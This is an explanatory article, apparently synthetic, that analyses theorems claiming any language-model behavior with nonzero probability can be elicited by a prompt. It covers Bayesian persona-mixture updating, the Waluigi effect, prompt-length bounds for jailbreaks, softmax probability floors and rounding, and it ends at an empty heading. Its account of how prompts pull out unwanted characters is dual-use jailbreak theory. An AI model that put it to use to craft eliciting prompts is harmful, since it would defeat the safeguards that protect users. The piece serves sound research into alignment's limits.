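# Zero and negligible probability in claims that any language-model behavior can be prompted

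## The claim, and the three probabilities it can refer to

A large language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A sampler draws one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Developers of chat assistants train their models further to make abusive or dangerous replies rare, a process researchers call alignment. Users have nevertheless written prompts, called "jailbreaks", that still produce such replies.

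Elicitation theorems are attempts to explain jailbreaks mathematically. They state that, under given assumptions, some prompt makes a model show a given behavior. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves the best-known one. Its abstract applies the theorem to "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", where "finite" means greater than zero. The paper concludes that an alignment method that weakens a behavior without removing it leaves the model open to hostile prompts.

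Read literally, this claim covers nearly everything a model could write, because the softmax function at the end of a standard language model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Whether the theorem covers that much depends on which probability must be above zero. "Nonzero probability" can mean at least three things, and telling them apart requires knowing how the theorem represents a language model.

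### A model as a mixture of characters

A language model defines a probability distribution P over strings, in which the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A prompt conditions this distribution, so the probability of a reply after a prompt is the probability of the prompt followed by the reply, divided by the probability of the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues treat P as a blend. A model learns from many sources of text, some polite and some vicious, and one can regard its distribution as a weighted sum of the distributions that those sources induce. Sorting the sources into two groups, badly behaved and well behaved, and adding up each group leaves two components:

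P = αP− + (1−α)P+

Each component is a character, meaning a way of writing that persists through the text. P− is the unwanted character and P+ is everything else. The weight α is the unwanted character's share of the mixture before any prompt.

The argument depends on applying the formula to whole texts. It is as though someone tossed a biased coin once, before the first word, to pick an author, who then wrote the whole text. A reader could work out from the opening lines which author the coin had picked. If someone tossed the coin again for every word, the opening lines would give no clue to the author of the next word, and no prompt could shift the odds. Wolf and colleagues state that they assume the mixture for the accumulating text, not for the reply to a particular prompt.

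Nobody can read α directly from a real model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components, and their experiments use copies of a model fine-tuned to behave badly in place of P−.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the unwanted character's share after the model has processed a prompt s:

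current weight = αP−(s) / (αP−(s) + (1−α)P+(s))

The rule is easier to follow in odds. The odds of the unwanted character after the prompt equal the odds before it, α/(1−α), multiplied by the likelihood ratio P−(s)/P+(s). This ratio is how many times more likely the prompt s is under P− than under P+.

Suppose an unwanted character has a weight of one in a billion, and an attacker writes a prompt made of sentences that this character would be 1,000 times more likely to write than the rest would. Each sentence multiplies the character's odds by 1,000.

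| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the unwanted character | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | about even | 50% |
| 4 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The first two sentences of the prompt seem to have almost no effect. After the third, about half of all replies come from the unwanted character, and after the fourth nearly all do. The attacker never changed the model or its α. The prompt supplied evidence about who was writing, and the calculation is the same even though the attacker planted that evidence.

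Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. The usual unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The character in the example starts 20.7 nats behind and gains 6.9 with every sentence. These figures are invented, but they fall within the ranges Wolf and colleagues suggest from their experiments on LLaMA models and the fine-tuned stand-ins, which are a starting deficit of 18 to 30 nats and a gain of 5 to 20 nats per sentence.

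Real models do seem to behave somewhat like this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same equation (log odds after the prompt equal log odds before it plus the log of the likelihood ratio) to small open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts contained up to 128 question-and-answer examples in which the assistant answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would, and the paper measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. The probability rose slowly, then steeply around one half, then leveled off, much as in the table. On data not used for fitting, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98.

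Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviors that they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the close fit is not evidence about behaviors that are harder to prompt. They also had to assume that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the attacker in the example would need nine sentences instead of three to reach even odds.

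In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers looked for the same shift by having a model write text in a role, then feeding that text back under either the original role description or a generic instruction saying that the model is a helpful assistant. They recorded the model's surprise at each token, which is high when the token had a low probability. Surprise stayed low throughout under the matching role description. Under the generic instruction, average surprise declined toward that level as the text went on, and they interpret this as the model's weight moving from the Assistant to the role. One would also expect surprise to fall in any model that adapts to the style of its input, so the result is compatible with the mixture picture but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

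### Three readings of "nonzero probability"

*The probability of a token after one prompt* is the number that a language model computes. It is specific to that prompt. An insult can have a tiny probability of being the next word after "Dear Sir or Madam" and a large one in a transcript of a street quarrel. A probability above zero in the polite context does not show whether another context would raise it.

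The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities, so it is above zero whenever they all are. It is also tiny for ordinary text. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, far below the one in a billion of the example, yet it may be the kind of reply the developer wants. Many strings can show a behavior such as rudeness. The behavior's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a fixed query shows it, is the sum of the probabilities of all those strings. This sum is the most natural meaning of a behavior's "probability of being exhibited".

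*The weight of a persistent character*, α, is a property of the mixture as a whole and is fixed before anyone types anything. In their theorem, Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero and that the unwanted character's behavior meets certain conditions, and they derive a prompt from these assumptions.

The last two are linked by an implication that holds in only one direction. If an unwanted character has positive weight, every string it could write has positive probability under the whole model, at least α times its probability under P−. A coin-tossing example shows that the converse is false. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) describes a scientist who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from independent tosses with a chance of one half. The scientist gives every sequence of n digits a probability of one half to the power n, which is positive, but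 after watching 100 zeros in a row still puts the chance of a one next at one half. Similarly, a language model with a one-in-a-billion chance of a rude sentence at every point, whatever came before, would give positive probability to every rude string. After a prompt of a hundred rude sentences, the chance that the next sentence is rude would still be one in a billion. Rudeness is therefore not promptable in this model, if a behavior counts as promptable when some prompt, of any length, makes the model show it with high probability.

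Calling any string a character does not rescue the literal reading, because positive probability alone does not make a character "persistent". For example, one can define a "character" that writes one particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses and nothing else, and give it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The distribution over sequences is then a mixture of this character and the rest. Each matching toss in a prompt roughly doubles the character's odds, so it becomes as likely as the rest only after 99 tosses, when one toss remains to predict. A prompt therefore has to contain almost the whole string to elicit it. Wolf and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a persistent unwanted character be badly behaved on average after every possible prompt, and that it stay distinguishable from the rest sentence after sentence.

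### Cromwell's rule

The difference between a zero and a very small α has a counterpart in Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them by Bayes' rule. Because the rule multiplies, a hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid and proposed that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. He suggested calling this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

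The entry *Bayesian Epistemology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same exception in describing how surprising evidence raises confidence in a hypothesis "unless it is zero to begin with". In log odds, a weight of 10⁻⁹ lies 20.7 nats below even odds and a weight of 10⁻⁹⁰ lies 207 nats below, while a weight of zero lies infinitely far below. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out, no finite run of observations covers an infinite distance.

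The rule explains much of the appeal of the elicitation theorem. If alignment lowers the unwanted character's weight without making it zero, enough evidence can raise it again. But Lindley writes that, with positive probabilities, data "can eventually accumulate" to make a hypothesis almost certain provided that it is true, because data from a true hypothesis tend to favor it. The writer of a prompt, however, chooses the data, which helps an attacker. The unwanted character need not be "true", and a few well-chosen sentences can stand in for a long run of honest observation. The attacker still needs sentences that the two characters would write with different probabilities. If P− and P+ assign every sentence the same probability, the likelihood ratio stays at one and the weight does not change, whether or not it is positive.

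Lindley's coin also shows a limit on what a reasoner can learn. If the scientist is no longer certain that the probability is one half and spreads some weight over every possible bias, then after a long run of zeros the forecast for the next digit follows the observed frequency. After a strictly alternating sequence, however, the forecast remains near one half, because the scientist gave no weight to the idea that each digit depends on the one before. Adding that idea fixes the alternating case but leaves longer patterns unlearned. Evidence changes the probability only of hypotheses that had some weight at the start. By analogy, a prompt can strengthen the characters that training left in the mixture, but the fact that every token is possible does not add any others.

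### The Waluigi effect

The mixture picture became prominent in the alignment debate in March 2023, when Cleo Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* on the forum LessWrong. Nardo describes a language model as a "superposition" of text-generating processes, with prior weights that come from training and that prompts update in a "roughly-bayesian way". The Waluigi effect, named after the scheming counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi, is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. In Nardo's example, a chatbot scripted to denounce croissants is a blend of a character who hates croissants and one who is only pretending to, since stories with strict rules tend to include rebels.

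Nardo writes in the post that, with a well-made prompt, the undesirable processes "will permanently vanish to near-zero". Under Bayes' rule, a process at near-zero probability has not vanished permanently. If a good prompt pushes an unwanted character down to one in a billion, three sentences like those in the example bring it back to even odds. A process can vanish permanently only if some probability is exactly zero, as in a toy case from the comments under the post. Luigi always writes A, while Waluigi writes A or B with equal chance. Each A doubles the odds in favor of Luigi but never eliminates Waluigi. A single B eliminates Luigi for good, because Luigi writes B with probability zero.

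The commenter also used this case against Nardo's claim that a long enough conversation will always end with the unwanted character in charge. If the two characters start out equally likely, each further A makes a B less probable, and the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%. Nardo later conceded in the comments that such transitions "aren't inevitable". A summary of a planned follow-up, also in the comments, describes a deeper difficulty. The same model can be split into characters in many ways, so a theory of characters risks being arbitrary or trivial. Counting the coin sequence as its own character is an example of the trivial kind.

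Later that year Wolf and colleagues cited Nardo's post as an informal source of the idea and gave it a mathematical form. The picture is still in use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes that models learn to simulate diverse characters during their initial training and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, some of the other characters may well survive with small positive weights. But a positive weight doesn't by itself mean that someone could bring a character out. The character also has to persist, there has to be text that distinguishes it from the rest, and somebody has to find a prompt of the right length.

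## How a positive weight is turned into a prompt

Wolf and colleagues turn these requirements into definitions in a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. From the definitions they derive a formula for the length of a prompt that brings out the unwanted character.

### Scoring behavior

The framework starts with a scoring function B for each kind of behavior, such as politeness, honesty or harmlessness. B assigns every piece of text a number from −1 (very bad by that standard) to +1 (very good). Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence has a true score. They concede that this simplifies real judgments, since some behaviors are hard to define and a passage can be objectionable even when none of its sentences is.

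A model's expected score is the average of B over everything it might write, with each text counted in proportion to its probability. After a prompt s, the average runs over the possible replies to s:

B_P(s) = the sum, over all replies r, of B(r) × P(r | s)

A model can have a high average score and still occasionally give bad replies. If one in 200 of its replies scores −1 and the rest score +1, its expected score is 0.99.

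For a given γ between −1 and 0, a model is "γ-prompt-misalignable" if, for every positive ε, some prompt brings its expected score below γ + ε. If γ is close to −1, this property is nearly the same as the behavior being promptable. If γ is −0.2, the property is much weaker, because a model that writes the worst possible sentence 60% of the time and the best possible one 40% of the time averages −0.2.

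If P = αP− + (1−α)P+, the expected unprompted score of P is α times that of P− plus (1−α) times that of P+. So in any split of a model into two parts, one part behaves at least as badly as the whole and the other at least as well. The theorem needs more than such a split, because a worse part is easy to find and finding one doesn't show that a prompt can elicit its behavior.

### The conditions on the unwanted character

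Wolf and colleagues call a behavior "α,β,γ-distinguishable" in a model if someone can split the model into P− and P+ so that these conditions hold:

- The weight α of P− is greater than zero.
- P− has an expected score of γ or lower after every possible prompt.
- After every possible prompt, the next sentence that P− writes carries on average more than β nats of evidence for P− over P+.

The evidence that a sentence s provides for P− over P+ after a prompt s₀ is the log-likelihood ratio, ln(P−(s|s₀)/P+(s|s₀)). Its average over sentences drawn from P− is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero when P− and P+ give every sentence the same probability, and infinite when P− gives positive probability to a sentence to which P+ gives zero.

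As a toy example of the conditions, suppose there are only two sentences, a rude one that scores −1 and a polite one that scores +1. P− produces the rude one with probability 0.9 and P+ with probability 0.1, regardless of what came before. Their expected scores are −0.8 and +0.8. A rude sentence is nine times as likely under P− as under P+, so it adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence for P−, and a polite sentence subtracts the same amount. A sentence from P− therefore adds 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats, on average. The example meets the conditions with γ = −0.8, any positive α and any β below 1.76.

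It meets them easily because its characters ignore context. The requirement "after every possible prompt" is much harder to meet if a character's behavior depends on context, because P− must still behave badly after ten pages of kind text or an unrelated text such as a knitting pattern.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 is the elicitation theorem at the center of the paper. If a behavior is α,β,γ-distinguishable in a model, the model is γ-prompt-misalignable. The main text gives only the quantities on which the prompt's length depends, and the proof in the appendix supplies the formula:

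number of sentences = (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The first term in the bracket is the unwanted character's initial deficit. The second is the further evidence needed to get within ε of that character's behavior, and ln 4 is a constant from the proof. Dividing by β, the evidence gained per sentence, converts the total from nats to sentences.

The prompt comes from the texts of n sentences that P− might write. The log likelihood ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its sentences, each taken in the context of the sentences before it. Each sentence's log ratio averages more than β nats, so the log ratio of a whole text averages more than nβ nats. Since the texts cannot all fall below their average, at least one has a log ratio above nβ nats and can serve as the prompt.

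In the toy model, texts of 14 sentences generated by P− gain 24.6 nats on average. The text of 14 rude sentences gains 30.8 nats, but most texts contain one or two polite sentences, which are evidence against P−. The proof relies only on some text gaining at least the average, and it gives no method for finding one.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of P+ in the mixture after a prompt s is at most ((1−α)/α) × P+(s)/P−(s). For the chosen prompt, P+(s)/P−(s) is below e^(−nβ), so the weight of P+ is below e^(−nβ)/α. For any positive α, however small, this bound shrinks by a factor of e^β with each added sentence, so the weight of P− approaches 1.

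After the prompt, the model's replies are a mixture of those P− and P+ would give, in proportion to their current weights. Scores range from −1 to +1, so the expected scores of P− and P+ differ by at most 2. The whole model's expected score therefore differs from that of P− by at most twice the remaining share of P+. Making that share smaller than ε/2 takes (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 2) sentences. Wolf and colleagues use ln 4 instead of ln 2, which brings the share below ε/4, half of what is needed.

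Finally, P− scores γ or lower after this prompt, so the whole model scores below γ + ε. This step requires P− to behave badly after every prompt, because the proof shows that a suitable prompt exists without showing which one it is.

For a weight of one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bracket is 20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 24.4 nats. Dividing by 5 gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. The table shows the effect of such a prompt, assuming each sentence gains exactly 5 nats. The scores of −0.8 for P− and +0.8 for P+ are invented.

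| Sentences in the prompt | Evidence for P− (nats) | Current weight of P− | Expected score of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000001% | +0.80 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.3% | +0.79 |
| 4 | 20 | 33% | +0.28 |
| 5 | 25 | 98.6% | −0.78 |
| 6 | 30 | 99.99% | −0.80 |

As in the earlier table, almost all of the change comes within two sentences.

The formula gives an upper bound, so shorter prompts may be enough, as Wolf and colleagues note about their bounds in general. For the toy model with the same α and ε, it gives 14 sentences, but 11 rude sentences already bring the score to −0.75. Wolf and colleagues also prove that long prompts sampled from P− usually succeed, on the further assumption that the evidence does not vary too widely around its average. Attackers, however, can sample only from substitutes for P−, such as the fine-tuned models described earlier.

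The guarantee covers only the next sentence. Extending it to long replies, such as a full set of instructions for making a weapon, would require scoring whole paragraphs or documents, and Wolf and colleagues note that this would change the values of α and β.

The evidence per sentence need not stay constant. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let it decline as the prompt grows, provided the decline is slow enough for the total evidence to grow without limit. A suitable prompt still exists, but it has to be longer. If the total were bounded, the theorem would fail. For example, if no text, however long, could supply more than 15 nats in favor of a character with a starting weight of one in a billion, the character's current weight would never rise above about 0.3%, the level in the three-sentence row of the table.

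### The wording of the abstract

In the abstract of the first version, the claim about any behavior with a "finite probability" had no qualification. Later versions, including the abstract by Wolf and colleagues for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML, add "within the limits of this framework". This qualification makes the sentence accurate, but a reader who does not know the framework cannot tell how much it excludes.

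The theorem assumes much more than a finite probability. One possible string is enough to give a behavior a finite probability, but the theorem requires a character that meets all three conditions.

The introduction to the first version also departs from the theorem by stating informally that there is a prompt that leads to negative behavior "with probability 1". The theorem shows that prompts can bring the model as close as one likes to P−, but P− may itself misbehave only some of the time. In the toy model, P− is rude nine times in ten, so no prompt can make the next sentence rude more often than that.

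In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues describe α as the "zero shot probability of negative behavior", meaning its probability without any prompt. This conflates the weight of a character with the behavior's elicitation probability. The two are equal if P− always behaves badly and P+ never does, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose P− has a weight of one in a billion and P+ is rude once in a million replies. A tester who samples replies will measure a rudeness rate of about one in a million, nearly all of it from P+. Using that rate as α in the formula would understate the starting deficit by 6.9 nats. The tester would also measure one in a million if P− did not exist, and in that case the theorem would not give a prompt of any length.

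According to the slides, the main finding is that a language model with frozen parameters "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". This holds for models that satisfy the proof's premises, but the proof does not establish whether a particular model does.

### A counterexample and its withdrawal

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic in an online discussion objected that the abstract could not be true in full generality and offered a counterexample to the theorem. The critic later withdrew the counterexample, but it shows why the theorem has its conditions.

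The imagined model writes only the symbols A, B and C. With probability 0.8 it writes A, whatever came before. Otherwise it writes C if there is no preceding text and B if there is. C is the bad behavior and scores −1, while A and B score +1. The critic split the model into P+, which always writes A, and P−, which has a weight of 0.2 and writes C when there is no preceding text and B when there is.

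| | On a blank page | After any text |
|---|---|---|
| P− (weight 0.2) writes | C | B |
| P+ (weight 0.8) writes | A | A |

The two characters never write the same symbol, so a single symbol from P− is infinite evidence for P−, and the split satisfies the evidence condition for any β. With an empty prompt, P− scores −1. If the theorem applied, some prompt would make the model write C almost every time, but none does, because the model writes C only as the first symbol, with probability 0.2.

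Another participant replied that the definition requires P− to score at or below γ after every prompt. The condition is on the supremum of its scores, the highest it can reach after any prompt. The critic had read it as the infimum, the lowest, which would require bad behavior after at least one prompt. After the prompt "C", P− writes B, which scores +1, so the model falls outside the theorem. The critic accepted the correction.

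The example is also flawed because its split holds symbol by symbol but not for whole texts. Under a mixture of whole texts, a page that begins with C must come from P−, so the next symbol would certainly be B, but the critic's model still writes A with probability 0.8. This is easy to fix by having the model choose an author once and keep it, so that it writes AAAA... with probability 0.8 and CBBB... with probability 0.2. The mixture then holds for whole texts and the evidence condition holds for everything P− writes, yet no prompt produces C.

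Even after the repair, the example does not refute Theorem 1, because P− still turns harmless after its first symbol. It does refute the unqualified sentence in the first abstract, because the probability of writing C is 0.2, which is finite, and no prompt can raise it. The example would also work without exact zeros. If every "never" became "once in a billion times", the chance of C after any prompt would be one in a billion, and C would still not be promptable.

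In their slides, Wolf and colleagues state the theorem more briefly, requiring only that the score of P− lie below γ and omitting the condition about every prompt. The repaired example is a counterexample to this shorter version, taken literally.

### What the premises leave out

After the correction, the critic still objected that the premises contain nearly all of the conclusion. If bad behavior is possible after every prompt, and a user can always supply more evidence for it, then enough evidence makes it probable. That is a fair description of the proof, which consists of an average, Bayes' rule and a bound on scores. It is less fair to the formula, because the premises alone do not make it obvious that a character with a weight of one in a billion could become dominant after five sentences. But the objection is useful because the debate should be about whether real models satisfy the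 premises.

The theorem depends on the mixture assumption. A model that ignores its prompt, like the one with the fixed chance of rudeness described earlier, can write good and bad sentences that are as different as one likes, but no prompt changes its behavior. The theorem does not apply because the model contains no author who always writes bad sentences. The probability that the model writes only bad sentences shrinks toward zero as the text grows.

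A model can pose a problem for the theorem by disregarding only some of the sentences in its prompt. For example, a chat assistant could learn to treat insults pasted into a user's message as quotations that have no bearing on how its own reply should sound. Those insults would then supply little or no evidence, however many the attacker pasted.

The character writing a text may also change partway through. A hidden Markov model describes this process with an unseen state (here, the current character) that can change at each step. Suppose a bad character always writes sentences that score −1, a good one always writes sentences that score +1, and the good character replaces the bad one with probability 0.3 after each sentence the bad one writes. Even if the prompt makes it certain that the bad character wrote the last sentence, the next sentence has only a 70% chance of being bad, so no prompt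 can bring its expected score below −0.4.

Human writing often mixes good and bad speakers in one text. A novel gives lines to its villain and its hero, and a forum thread collects replies from cruel and kind people. *The Waluigi Effect* describes a milder case, in which a model simulates a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II, so one text contains two simulated people. If the character is the author of the whole text, P− must be allowed to write good sentences when the other person speaks. If each person is a character, no character lasts for the whole text. Either way, P− may not meet the condition of scoring badly after every prompt.

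A model that does not meet the conditions of Theorem 1 may still be unsafe, because those conditions are sufficient for a prompt to exist but not necessary. If the handover in the example happened once in a hundred sentences rather than three times in ten, the premises would still fail, since after a long enough run of good sentences the writer who began as the bad character has probably handed over. But a prompt could push the expected score down to nearly −0.98, so for practical purposes the behavior would be promptable.

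### Support for the mixture assumption

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture in an appendix, arguing that an unprompted language model assigns probabilities to text according to the statistics of its training data. They say one can therefore always write the model as a sum of components by introducing a hidden variable, such as the source of each text (their slides name GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia). They add that such a mixture would explain why real models' replies depend so heavily on context.

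The algebra correctly shows that a split exists, but it does not show that the split meets the conditions. Wolf and colleagues build P− from every component, or persona, whose expected score is below γ without a prompt. Theorem 1 needs a P− whose expected score stays at or below γ after every prompt. A hostile forum may score −0.5 on average, yet its members may reply politely to a polite question about bicycle repair. If they do, a P− built this way fails the condition.

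Further training also complicates the defense. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model's probabilities no longer simply follow the statistics of the original text. The hostile forum's share of the training data is then a poor guide to the weight of any hostile character in the finished assistant. That character may have a lower weight or behave differently.

One can weaken the condition somewhat. The prompt in the proof comes from texts that P− itself writes, so its behavior after a text it is unlikely to write, such as a knitting pattern, hardly matters. If P− behaves badly after most of its own texts, and most of its long texts also supply enough evidence, then some text both supplies enough evidence and is followed by bad behavior. The slides already relax the evidence condition similarly, by averaging over texts that P− writes. These weaker premises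 are more plausible for a source such as a hostile forum, because a thread that has been abusive for thirty messages probably continues that way. A source whose threads regularly calm down would still not satisfy them.

Wolf and colleagues also looked inside the LLaMA models for signs of separate components. They took statements expressing the desired or undesired side of about a hundred behaviors, such as agreeableness or a desire for power, and recorded each model's internal representation of the last token of each statement. A simple classifier trained on these representations separated the two sides with about 95% average accuracy in both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. From this separation they derived an approximate division of the next-token probabilities into a good part and a bad part.

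The classifier's accuracy supports the idea that models can tell desired from undesired text, which the evidence condition requires. The division of next-token probabilities into a good part and a bad part is less helpful, because it applies to one token after one prompt. A model that tossed a new coin for every word would also have this division, yet no prompt would affect its behavior. The theorem requires a character that persists from the first sentence to the last, and representations of single statements give little information about persistence.

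Experiments on whether models follow Bayes' rule when they learn from a prompt bear on the question more directly. Bayes' rule for the weights follows by algebra once a mixture of whole texts describes the model, so the experiments test whether a particular small set of persistent hypotheses describes the model well. Bigelow and colleagues found a close fit for personas such as the psychopath.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran a more controlled test with biased coins. The language models often started with a biased prior, so their predictions were off before the prompt contained any flips. As flips were added, the models broadly followed Bayesian updates, and most of the remaining error came from the poor prior rather than faulty updating. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

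This result is mildly encouraging for the elicitation theorem. An error in the prior only changes how far the weight has to rise, and more evidence can make up for it, whereas a flaw in the updating could stop the weight from rising at all. The finding about instructions suggests, by analogy, that a long run of examples could override a developer's written rule about how the assistant should behave. But the hypotheses in this experiment are persistent by design. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has the same bias on every flip, and it is uncertain whether a character in a language model is as steady.

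## Where a language model can and cannot give exact zero

The mixture assumption is hard to satisfy. The abstract's looser condition, that a behavior has some probability above zero, is met almost automatically because of the last step of a language model's computation.

By that step the model has computed a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any ordinary number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

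P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and V is the vocabulary size. Any finite power of e is positive, and a sum of finitely many such powers is finite, so the fraction is positive for every token.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 5, 0 and −20. Their probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Lowering the third logit by 10 divides that token's probability by about 22,000, however low it already is. Only a logit of minus infinity would make the probability exactly zero. Training changes a model's weights by finite amounts, so it can lower a logit as far as one likes but not to minus infinity.

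### A floor that holds after every prompt

A probability that is positive after every prompt could still shrink toward zero as prompts get longer. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, a small recurrent network that at each step writes either the letter "a" or a marker that ends the text. An internal number grows by one with every letter, and after t letters the probability of stopping is 1/(e^t + 1). This is one half at the start, about 1 in 22,000 after ten letters and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after a hundred. The network has only about a 70% chance of ever stopping, even though it could stop at any step.

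Du and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot behave like this. Their proof uses compactness. In ordinary space a compact region is one that is bounded and includes its own edges, and a continuous function on such a region always reaches its lowest value somewhere in it. The proof follows the vectors through the network:

- Each input vector is the sum of a token vector from a finite list and a position vector with entries between −1 and 1, so all inputs lie in one compact region.
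- An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its inputs. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, however many there are, so a longer prompt cannot push the outputs outside a fixed region.
- The remaining operations are continuous functions of one vector at a time, and continuous functions map compact regions to compact regions.
- The number of layers is fixed, so the final vector stays in a single compact region whatever the length of the prompt.

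The probability of stopping is a continuous function of the final vector, and softmax keeps it above zero everywhere in the region, so its lowest value there is also above zero. This argument does not apply to the recurrent network, because its depth grows with the length of the text.

Du and colleagues needed the result only for the end-of-text token, but their argument works for any token. Applying it to every token gives each one a lowest probability, and the smallest of these is a probability floor, a positive number that no token's probability falls below after any prompt.

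Compactness shows that a floor exists, and the range of the logits determines its size. Most current models normalize the final vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the output weights. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains, this puts the vectors on a sphere and the logits on a high-dimensional ellipse. An ellipse is bounded, so each logit has a highest and a lowest possible value, set by the weights and the same for every prompt.

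Let L be a number large enough that every logit lies between −L and L. The numerator in the softmax formula is then at least e^(−L). Each of the V terms in the denominator is at most e^L, so the whole denominator is at most V × e^L. Dividing gives the floor:

P(token i) ≥ e^(−2L) / V

The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a family of open models from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The models pass each final logit z through the function 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The lowest probability a token can have is therefore about e⁻⁶⁰/256,000, or 3.4 × 10⁻³². This is about 72 nats below certainty, a gap that also limits how far one token of a prompt can raise a character's weight.

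A string of T tokens has a probability of at least the per-token floor raised to the power T. In Gemma 2, this lower bound is about 10⁻³¹⁴⁷ for any 100 tokens after any prompt.

This is a worst case, in which one token has a logit of −30 and all the others have 30. Large logits do occur in these models. On tasks with two possible answers, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that at the midpoint between two internal states the uncapped logits of the answer tokens had a median size of about 42, which the cap reduces to under 27. But in a typical distribution, probability falls fairly gradually among the less likely tokens. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) found that in small models the logits of the top 2,000 tokens fall roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank, so probability falls as a power of the rank. If the slope were 2 (an invented figure)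 and the line continued to the last of 256,000 tokens, that token would have about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the top token's probability, about twenty orders of magnitude above the floor.

### Rounding

The floor is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited range and precision, so a small enough probability can round to zero.

*DeepStability* (2022) works through a naive softmax program with inputs of −1,000, −10,000 and −1,000,000. All three exponentials are too small for the number format to represent, so they underflow to zero and the program divides zero by zero. Standard libraries avoid this by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, as *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes. The top token's exponential is then 1, and a token whose logit is g lower has an exponential of e^(−g).

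In the common 32-bit format, positive numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so a token's probability becomes zero once the gap g passes roughly 87. In Gemma 2 the gap cannot exceed 60, so no token underflows in this format. In 16-bit half precision, the smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gap of about 17 is enough. In either format, a token with zero probability after one prompt can have positive probability after another that narrows the gap. Its probability would be zero for every prompt only if the gap always stayed that wide.

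The 32-bit format is much coarser near 1 than near 0. Adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it at 1, so when one token leads the rest by more than about 16.6 nats, its computed probability is exactly 1. A tester who subtracts that from 1 to find the chance of any other token will get zero, even if the computer has stored a positive probability for each of them. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this effect "Softmax Collapse" and describes how it affects training. The loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct token, which is the signal for raising its logit. Rounding can therefore remove some of the training pressure that would have lowered the other tokens' probabilities further.

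The probability of a whole string underflows to zero far more easily than that of a single token. The ordinary 200-token reply from earlier has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which becomes zero when a program multiplies the token probabilities in 32-bit floating point. Programmers avoid this by adding their logarithms instead.

Sampling can also rule out a token even when the model gives it a nonzero probability. A typical sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one slice per token, each as wide as that token's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose slice contains it. Suppose the random-number generator can return 2²⁴ evenly spaced values, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A slice narrower than this spacing may fall between two values, and then the sampler never picks its token. If the slice does contain a value, the token comes up more often than the model's probability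 implies. Which happens depends on where the slice lies, and so on the prompt. Resolving a probability as small as Gemma 2's floor would take about 105 random bits for each token.

### Truncation

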